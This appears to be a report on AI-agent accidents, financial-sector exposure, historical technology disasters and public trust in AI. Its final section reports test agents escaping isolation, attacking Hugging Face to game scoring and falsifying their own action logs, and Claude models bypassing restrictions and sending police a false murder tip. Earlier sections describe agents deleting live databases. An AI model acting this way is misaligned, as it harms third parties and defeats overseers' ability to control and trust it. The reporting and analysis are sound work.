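Human approval is much better suited to a few large decisions, such as buying another company, than to high-volume trading. Knight's average trade was only about 100 shares, so a rule that sent large orders to a manager would have caught few, if any. If a person had spent 30 seconds approving every order, only 90 could have gone out in 45 minutes. That would have prevented the disaster, but it would have made Knight's normal business impossible.

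Companies that use agents for small, frequent decisions need a limit on the total. Suppose an agent may pay any invoice of up to £10,000 without approval. If it pays one a second and nobody notices for an hour, it can send out £36 million without breaking the rule. A daily limit of £500,000 would cap each day's loss, provided that the agent can't raise the limit. The limit is therefore safest outside the agent, for example in the bank's payment software.

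### Nine seconds to delete a database

So far, the best-known business accidents caused by AI agents have mostly involved lost data. In an early case in 2025, Replit's assistant deleted a live database. In April 2026, another coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian news story, that in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. The developer had given it unrestricted permissions, and backups saved only part of the data.

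TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a similar accident, in which Anthropic's coding agent allegedly destroyed a developer's work, deleting more than 460 files a second. At that speed, a person watching the screen would have had little chance to save most of them.

In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition show, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. The producers had given the agent access to the server that held the finished programmes, and it erased months of work a few weeks before the release date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

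Agents have also been linked to outages. In December 2025, one of Amazon's cloud services was unavailable to some customers for 13 hours after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Financial Times reported the case two months later. Amazon blamed its staff for giving the tool too much access and said the AI was not at fault.

Victims have seldom published their financial losses, so the total is unknown. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a reason to find as many cases as it can, but companies also have reasons to keep such accidents quiet. At a hypothetical $1 million each, the 188 cases would have cost less than half of what Knight lost.

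A backup limits the damage from deletion, much as a loss limit does in trading. If a company copies its data every hour and keeps the copies where no agent can reach them, it loses at most an hour's work, plus the time it takes to restore the system. This protection is cheap and well understood, so a large company would have to be remarkably careless to fail because an agent deleted its files. A start-up with one database and no separate copy is in much more danger.

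Backups help less when nobody notices a mistake. If an agent enters thousands of slightly wrong prices, the company may copy the errors into every backup and keep losing money on each sale. Small mistakes can also accumulate over a long task.

### How much authority financial firms give AI

Banks and trading firms already use AI widely but rarely let agents control money. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports its latest industry survey, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions used agents to support decisions, and 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules. Only 2% had agents with broad freedom to act. No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as trading or making payments within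 the next year.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. These firms have traded with computers for years, so they don't distrust automation in general. Ordinary trading software follows rules that engineers can inspect, although Knight's case shows that engineers may not do this well enough.

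The firms in the survey reported their own figures, and those that volunteered may be better run than the rest. Even their controls looked patchy. Although 94% had company-wide AI policies or standards, only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously. Barings collapsed even though it had policies and an audit had identified many of its problems.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has set out 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, but they are voluntary. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft issued in June, recommends more human oversight for riskier and more autonomous systems. The final version, published in October, includes a test at a large life insurer, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). People could manipulate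 the insurer's AI agents into trying to enter forbidden systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found this before the agents could do any harm, which is a point in favour of testing.

People can't watch every action of an agent that handles thousands of payments. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the FSB's draft as accepting this limit. Automatic monitoring could keep up. A simple rule that blocks payments above a fixed total may be more reliable than asking a second language model whether the payments look reasonable.

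### When many firms act alike

A company can also get into trouble because its competitors' systems behave like its own. Suppose each of ten banks has a 10% chance of selling £1 billion of bonds on a given day. On average, they sell £1 billion between them. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten sell on the same day is one in ten billion. If they all follow the same model, given the same information, the chance is one in ten, and buyers must then absorb £10 billion of bonds at once. Real banks fall in between, because they give their models different data and instructions.

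Automatic limits can make this worse if they force firms to sell. Imagine ten funds that own the same shares. The first sells if the price falls by 5%, the second if it falls by 6%, and so on up to 14%. If each sale pushes the price down by another percentage point, an initial fall of 5% triggers all ten sales and grows to 15%. A limit that only blocks new orders, the kind Knight needed, does not have this effect.

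In his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that a stable financial system absorbs a shock while an unstable one amplifies it. In November 2026 the committee warned that AI agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to react. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) notes that this could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended.

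AI agents could contribute to a bank's failure even if each one acted sensibly for its owner. In March 2023, customers of the American lender Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a single day without the help of AI agents, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. If millions of savers had agents that moved their money at the first sign of trouble, a weak bank might have hours to find cash instead of days. Some institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

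The committee considers agents' use in the most important financial functions still limited, so the danger from herding among trading agents is mostly a forecast. To study it, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which puts AI portfolio managers into a simulated market. 凤凰网 also describes simulations at the Wharton business school in which trading programs gradually came to manipulate prices by responding to one another's trades, without communicating. Such experiments can show that an effect is possible, but real markets also contain people, regulators and many kinds of software.

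Dependence on the same suppliers is a more immediate problem. Outside companies provide 53% of the AI systems that British firms consider highly important, and three suppliers account for 79% of the firms' reported cloud and computing relationships. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. A faulty model update could therefore make many banks miscalculate their risks at once, just as CrowdStrike's update crashed computers at many airlines.

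The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concludes that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability", though it also finds that the British financial system has been resilient. In his August *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), had warned about advanced AI and a possible disorderly fall in markets.

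### Which companies are exposed

Trading firms and banks are the most exposed because they can commit huge sums within seconds, much of it borrowed. A bank with £5 of capital for every £100 of assets becomes insolvent if those assets lose more than 5% of their value. A manufacturer with no debt could survive the same percentage loss. It would also usually have more time to catch a mistake, because somebody would probably question an order for ten times too much steel before it was delivered.

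NYU Stern's *Do you know who pays if your AI agent goes rogue* suggests that the next firm harmed by a misbehaving agent will probably be one that had no part in building it, so responsibility may be unclear. Its example is a bank that licenses a model from one company, has another install it, and runs it on a third company's computers. If something went wrong, the bank might have to call all three to find out how to stop it. Everyone who understood Knight's router worked for the firm, and they still made the problem worse.

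An AI mistake could take longer to hurt a lender or insurer. The FSB reports that banks use AI to assess borrowers and insurers increasingly use it to decide whom to cover and at what price. Suppose a lender makes £10 billion of loans using a model that underestimates losses by three percentage points. The error will cost £300 million, but most borrowers keep up their payments at first, so the lender may repeat it for a year or two before the evidence is clear. A daily loss limit would not help, because the losses would not have appeared yet. The lender would need to cap the total it lent using a new model until enough of the loans had been repaid or had defaulted.

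Something similar happened to the American property company Zillow, which used algorithms to help it buy and resell houses. In 2021 it found it could not forecast prices well enough. It reduced the stated value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter, closed the business and announced that it would cut a quarter of its staff. Zillow survived because it had other income and stopped in time.

An AI mistake could destroy a major company, most plausibly a bank or trading firm that had let an AI system control borrowed money without a working limit. Few large firms appear to have done that yet. A bank could also fail more slowly with a less autonomous system, since managers may approve every loan and still rely on the same faulty AI estimate. That failure would look much like ordinary bad lending, and investigators might need months to work out how much of the loss was due to the AI.

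## When does one disaster turn people against a technology?

The number of deaths in a disaster is a poor guide to what happens to the technology. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, killed nobody, yet many people still blame it for the decline of the American nuclear industry. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, but an American airline was flying passengers in the model again by the end of 2020. Whether a disaster would end confidence in AI, as Wooldridge warns, depends on how people interpret the accident and how easily they can do without the technology.

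### Why some accidents frighten people more

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the American psychologist Paul Slovic compared how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, both ranked nuclear power first. Experts ranked it 20th, with motor vehicles first. The experts' ranking roughly followed each hazard's annual deaths, but the public also cared about other things.

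The most important factor was dread. People dread a hazard they can't control, especially if it could kill many at once or harm people who never agreed to the risk. Unfamiliarity also matters, as when a danger is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity.

Slovic also argued that people read an accident as a signal of future risk. A train crash may kill dozens without changing many people's opinion of trains, because most people already know roughly how often trains crash. But a small accident in an unfamiliar system can lead people to expect worse ones.

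This reaction can be rational. Suppose people think there is a 90% chance that a new kind of plant has a serious accident only once in 1,000 years, and a 10% chance that it has one every 10 years. If an accident happens in the first year, the chance that the plant is the dangerous kind rises from 10% to about 92%. One more train crash can't shift opinion that much, because people know the risk from thousands of earlier journeys.

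Slovic later helped develop a theory called the *social amplification of risk*. Engineers usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of an accident by the damage it would do. By that measure, one death every year is as bad as an accident that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years, but societies respond to the two very differently. Most people hear of an accident through journalists, officials, campaigners or friends, who can make it seem more or less alarming. People may then stop buying a product, sue its maker or demand new rules. These reactions can cost far more than the accident and hurt companies that had no part in it. Public discussion can also make a danger seem smaller, so steady losses get little attention.

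The theory explains famous accidents better than it predicts the next one, because a researcher looking back can nearly always find something that amplified the event.

### What six disasters ended

| Disaster | Deaths | What suffered most | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet airliner, 1954 | 56 in two crashes | One aircraft and its maker | Four years |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | New American reactors, already in decline | More than 30 years |
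| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 within months, perhaps thousands later | Some countries' nuclear programmes | Italy still has no nuclear power |
| Gene therapy trial, 1999 | 1 | One university's trials, and to some extent the field | Over a decade until Europe approved a treatment |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 1 officially from radiation, over 2,000 linked to the evacuation | Japan's and Germany's nuclear programmes | Permanently in Germany, partly in Japan |
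| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 in two crashes | One aircraft and its maker | 20 months on the ground in the United States |

### American reactors before and after 1979

American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists 42 orders in 1973 and 28 in 1974. The 2011 edition gives a total of 259 orders for the industry's whole history, which leaves only 13 after 1974.

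Money was the main reason US utilities postponed and cancelled reactors. In the second half of 1974, they postponed about half of their nuclear projects because their finances were worsening and they expected lower demand for electricity, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities eventually cancelled all 41 reactors they had ordered after 1973.

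The accident still made things worse. Regulators responded with stricter rules, which delayed plants already under construction and made them more expensive. By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*. They had spent about $10 billion on the cancelled ones. Watts Bar 2, a reactor in Tennessee, started up in 2016, 43 years after construction began, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

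Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, give the Three Mile Island accident much more of the blame. They argue that it turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the reactor fleet. They start from an official goal of 1,000 plants by 2000. But by 1979 utilities had ordered only about a quarter that many and new orders had almost stopped, so the country would have fallen far short of the goal even without the accident.

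Americans also kept using the reactors they had. The number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to a peak of 112 in 1990. Nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 4.5% in 1973 to 20% in 2010, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2010*. Even at Three Mile Island, the undamaged reactor restarted in 1985. Its owner did not announce its closure until 2017, according to *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?* by Pell, Hearty and Allard. In 2024 the owner announced a plan to reopen it and sell the electricity to Microsoft.

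### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was a far worse accident, but countries reacted differently. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, and the country had shut its last reactors by 1990. France, which had little coal or gas of its own, kept building reactors. The Soviet Union restarted the other reactors at Chernobyl, and the last of them ran until December 2000.

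In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan had been getting more than a quarter of its electricity from 54 reactors. It ran none of them from September 2013 to August 2015, and by late 2025 it had restarted 14. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. China stopped approving new plants for about a year and a half, then resumed one of the largest reactor-building programmes in the world.

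World nuclear output fell by about a tenth in the two years after Fukushima and did not pass its old record until 2024. The accident set the industry back by more than a decade, but only a few countries gave up nuclear power. In Germany, it sped up reactor closures that a 2002 law had already required and the government had postponed only months before the tsunami.

### The Comet

Britain's de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. The airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes without knowing what had gone wrong. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the government withdrew the aircraft's certificate to fly.

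Investigators then put a complete fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it thousands of times to imitate repeated flights, until the metal tore near a window. The cause was fatigue, the growth of small cracks under repeated stress.

De Havilland redesigned the aircraft, and the Comet 4 began the first transatlantic jet passenger service in October 1958. Boeing's 707, which was bigger and faster, followed three weeks later and sold many times more. De Havilland lost its lead because of the crashes, but they hardly slowed the adoption of jets. The Soviet Union had its own jet airliner in service by 1956, and within a few years jets had replaced propeller aircraft on most long routes.

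### Gene therapy

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder, which he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. He died four days later from a severe immune reaction.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the team had broken the trial's rules, and it stopped the university's gene therapy studies. The scientist who led the institute also had a stake in a company that could profit from the work. This resembles the commercial pressure Wooldridge complains about, although the treatment was still being tested.

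Trials continued elsewhere under closer supervision. Progress was slow, and a second setback came in 2002, when a French child whom doctors had successfully treated for an immune disorder developed leukaemia. European regulators approved their first gene therapy in 2012, and the FDA approved its first for an inherited disease in 2017. It is hard to say how much Gelsinger's death delayed these approvals, because researchers would have needed better viruses for carrying genes anyway.

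By 2025 gene therapy had enough successful products for regulators to treat a failure as one product's problem. The FDA asked the maker of Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, to stop shipping it after patients who had taken it died of liver failure, but other companies' gene therapies stayed on sale.

### The 737 MAX

Both 737 MAX crashes involved software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the model after the second crash. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, and American regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. China's airlines did not resume flying it until January 2023.

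Boeing delivered 806 airliners in 2018 and 380 in 2019, when Airbus, its main competitor, delivered 863. Airlines still carried a record number of passengers that year. People did not conclude that aircraft in general, or even other Boeings, were unsafe, and airlines ordered the MAX again once it was allowed to fly.

### How far distrust spreads from one AI system

People know that aircraft differ, but they may find it harder to tell AI systems apart. Psychologists have tested this with experiments on trust spillover. The best known are the 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023).

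In the first study, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong decisions in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

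Similar stories produced a similar gap among 300 people chosen to represent the US population and 202 people who worked or had trained in technology. The effect was modest in all three studies, at about 0.35 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other story about 60% of the time.

Longoni and colleagues trace the gap to a belief that algorithms are all alike. The gap almost disappeared when they told participants that different contractors had built the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common. It also disappeared when a person would check the second algorithm's work. Knowing more about AI made no difference.

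Everyone in these comparisons read about a failure, so the results show that distrust spreads further from an algorithm than from a person, but don't measure how much trust a failure destroys. The second algorithm also did the same job as the first. A fault in a benefits calculator is a reasonable clue about another benefits calculator, but a much weaker one about a program that drafts letters.

In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind or did its job. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others of its kind, were to behave immorally. Misconduct damaged the reputation of chatbots and human assistants by similar amounts.

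A second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs or humans in general. The bad AI raised the rating for all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 on a seven-point scale, but the bad human had no detectable effect on the rating for humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. Even after the misconduct, though, the rating for AIs was lower than the rating for humans, which was above 4 in either case. The bad human may have had less effect because participants already had long experience of people behaving badly.

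Their figures also suggest that distrust weakens as it spreads to broader groups of AIs. In the first experiment, the rise in the rating for chatbots as a group was 63% of the rise for the guilty chatbot. In the second, the rise for all AIs was only 39% of the rise for Ezal. The experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found something similar with a single AI system. Its 240 participants used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. If someone's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. If bad impressions carry over at the same rate, a 10-point loss would shrink to little more than 1 point by the third task. Participants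 also adjusted their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified, which could protect a good reputation from one failure but would slow the recovery of a bad one.

In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied spillover between unrelated algorithms. According to a summary by Biswas and colleagues, people became less willing to use the other algorithms after one had performed badly.

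The kind of mistake also matters. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a study in which people judged AI by human standards of difficulty and lost too much confidence in it when it failed at something easy for a person. AI's abilities are uneven, so a system that fails at an easy task may still be good at harder ones. An accident that any human would have avoided could therefore damage AI's reputation more than an equally deadly one that a human might also have caused.

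Sometimes people blame a person rather than the technology. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 219 of the participants saw a technician either succeed or fail with AI support. Failure reduced trust in the technician but had no detectable effect on trust in the AI, though a sample of that size could miss a small effect.

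### Stories and behaviour

Most of these experiments record what people say about imagined situations. Even then, their answers about future behaviour are less dramatic than their distrust. Longoni and colleagues asked 299 people whether they would apply for disability benefits if they needed them. Those who had read about an algorithm's mistake were somewhat less willing than those who had read about a person's mistake, but both groups still leaned towards applying. Another of their studies was about filing a consumer complaint, which people can more easily go without than an income. In that study, readers of the algorithm story leaned slightly against using the service.

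People who use AI can be slow to lose trust in it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with a chatbot and then answered again. Some of the chatbots always argued for the wrong answer.

| | Followed a chatbot that was always right | Followed a chatbot that was always wrong |
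|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not see the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

Without the correct answers, people could not tell a reliable chatbot from a useless one. In another of the study's experiments, participants followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, which seems inconsistent with the idea that people hold AI to a harsher standard. But answering a quiz is very different from getting into a driverless car, and the participants were not reacting to a recent disaster.

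People's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after bad advice may also fade. *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* followed people over several days and found that they relied less on inaccurate algorithms than on equally inaccurate humans, an effect that was strong at first and then weakened. Few other experiments last long enough to detect such a change, and Manoli and colleagues did not test whether the effect they found would last for weeks.

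Opinion can also worsen without a disaster. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a Swiss survey from 2022 and 2023, which found that people had become less willing to accept AI and wanted more human control. No single accident explains the change, which the researchers link to news coverage of AI's errors and biases. Yet millions of people were starting to use chatbots during the same period. Waymo similarly opened its paid robotaxi service despite the fears that followed Uber's fatal crash.

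### When people give a technology up

Six famous disasters show that public fear is rarely enough to end a technology. We can't tell from them exactly how much each condition matters, especially since people remember them because they were dramatic.

A disaster is much more likely to turn people against a technology when they have a good substitute. Italy could replace nuclear power by burning more gas and importing electricity, some of it from French reactors, whereas France had fewer alternatives. Airlines that lost the Comet could return to propeller aircraft, but these were slower, so demand for jets survived. People abandon a technology permanently only when the substitute is about as good or better, as the aeroplane was for passengers who might have crossed the ocean by airship.

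The number of people who depend on a technology also matters. Only two airlines flew Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and they carried a small number of wealthy passengers on it. In July 2000, a Concorde crashed near Paris, killing 113 people. Engineers strengthened the fuel tanks and tyres, and the aircraft returned to service in November 2001. But passenger numbers were disappointing and maintenance was expensive, so both airlines retired it in 2003. No airline has flown passengers at supersonic speed since. Gene therapy had even fewer users in 1999, but many patients had no other hope of a cure, and their families and doctors wanted the research to continue.

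The cause of a disaster can affect whether people turn against the whole technology. If investigators find a specific fault, such as cracks near a window, people can blame one product and its maker can fix it. If every version seems to share the danger, as with radiation in reactors and fire in hydrogen airships, a safe record elsewhere is less reassuring. Longoni and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, because distrust stopped spreading when people learned that the algorithms were different.

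A repair has to be credible as well as quick. BOAC put the Comet back in the air after ten weeks with changes based on guesswork, and a second crash discredited those changes. The later redesign addressed a demonstrated cause. Even a convincing repair can't save a technology that few customers need, as Concorde shows.

Several of these technologies were already in trouble before their disasters. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors, Germany had a law to close its own, and the airship had lost most of its government support. In such cases a disaster can end a business that might have failed anyway, and people often blame the disaster for the whole decline.

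Finally, a technology is easier to stop if a few people can decide for everyone. Households can't refuse the nuclear share of their electricity, so governments and utilities decided for them, and in Italy one referendum was enough to stop it. Harold Ickes could block the Zeppelin company's helium because the United States was the only large supplier. When many firms in many countries sell a product, an ordinary customer who loses faith in it affects one sale, and a government can ban it only within its own borders.

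## Have the AI incidents of 2026 destroyed trust in AI?

The AI incidents of 2026 have not destroyed trust in AI. Americans were already wary of AI when Wooldridge gave his warning in February 2026, and they have used it more since. In the following months, AI agents broke into another company's computers, a language model sent the police a false murder tip, and California sued OpenAI. None of this drove customers away in large numbers. But these events are only a partial test of his argument, because nobody died in them and there was very little to film.

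### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It launched tens of thousands of them, each supposed to work alone in an isolated environment.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

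Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained a successful falsification, always on a small scale.

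The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", to analyse much of it. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though they say every important removal is noted in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of AI models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July and published its findings on 26 August, the same day the investigators published theirs, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A *warning shot* is an incident serious enough to show a danger but less serious than the catastrophe itself.

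### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. One case dated from January, the month before Wooldridge's warning, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, so it couldn't have affected public trust in the months between.

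A second report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), followed on 9 October. It covers less serious behaviour on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In some cases Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and in others it got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or a password-like token. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

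In the best-known case, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a page about the murder, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it had seen "someone matching the description" in the area. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms.

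The tip ended up as spam and no detective followed it up. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October. That was more than eleven weeks after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", as quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch this kind of behaviour.

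### California's lawsuit

The White House responded to Anthropic's October report with a directive telling AI companies to secure their systems (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which he considers "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

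Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He argues this makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users.

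OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This argument may help in court, but it is awkward to make in public. If every laboratory has the problem, customers have less reason to think a rival's agents are safer, and distrust could spread as it did in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues.

So far, officials and many researchers have blamed the companies rather than the technology. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), a website run with AI researchers, Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen compared a rogue agent to a badly trained dog that someone brings to a playground on a weak leash. If the dog bites a child, the owner can't use its wildness as an excuse. People who see the incidents this way may want the companies punished, but they have no particular reason to give up AI.

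### Polls before and after the break-in

Pollsters asked similar questions before and after the break-in. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center reported that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly (Mitchell, 2026, *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society*). Between 24 and 28 September, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. Of these, 64% thought it was too fast, 8% too slow, and about a quarter about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

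A one-point difference between two pollsters is too small to show a change in opinion, but the polls could also have missed a real one. AP-NORC's margin of error was 2.9 points, and the difference between two polls of that size has a margin of about 4 points. If 40% of Americans had heard of the break-in and it changed the minds of one in ten of them, the national figure would rise by 4 points, which is barely enough to detect.

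For several years, Pew has also asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Pew poll | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Nearly all the change in the share of people who are mainly concerned about AI came between December 2022 and August 2023, when many people were trying ChatGPT for the first time. No famous AI accident happened in those months. The share has hardly changed since, even after the Grok pictures and the deaths linked to chatbots.

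YouGov found more movement in opinion. Its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The same people may have become more worried about particular dangers without changing their answer to Pew's broader question.

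The wording of a survey question greatly affects the answers. But Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys for the website Our World in Data and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. In Pew's latest survey, 37% chose the middle answer. Among those who took a side, concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by nearly six to one.

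Roser also cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This is consistent with Pew's 52%, because someone can be "somewhat concerned" about extinction and still, on balance, look forward to what AI will do.

### Opinion outside the United States

People in most other countries are more positive. Gallup found that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In a 2026 survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous.

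Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that fear of the future tended to be greater in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". These surveys show how opinion differs between countries, but not whether it changed after July. They suggest that American polls are a poor guide to how the rest of the world would react to a disaster, since people in many countries view AI much more favourably to begin with.

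### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, some Americans voted on whether to restrict the construction of *data centres*, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. Political Wire reported that month that CNBC had counted 41 local measures in 10 states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. According to the news site Capital B, opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

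These votes came closest to a public rejection of AI in 2026, but the voters' reasons had little to do with rogue agents. People have objected to power stations, motorways and airports on similar grounds without wanting to give up electricity, cars or flying. The towns were also not a random sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where residents are already unhappy.

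A town with a data centre bears the noise and the demand for water, while the benefits go to users all over the world. A resident can therefore vote against the building and keep using a chatbot that runs on computers elsewhere. If enough towns refuse, though, companies will have to build more slowly or pay more, which could hold AI back even if nobody stopped using it.

### What people did

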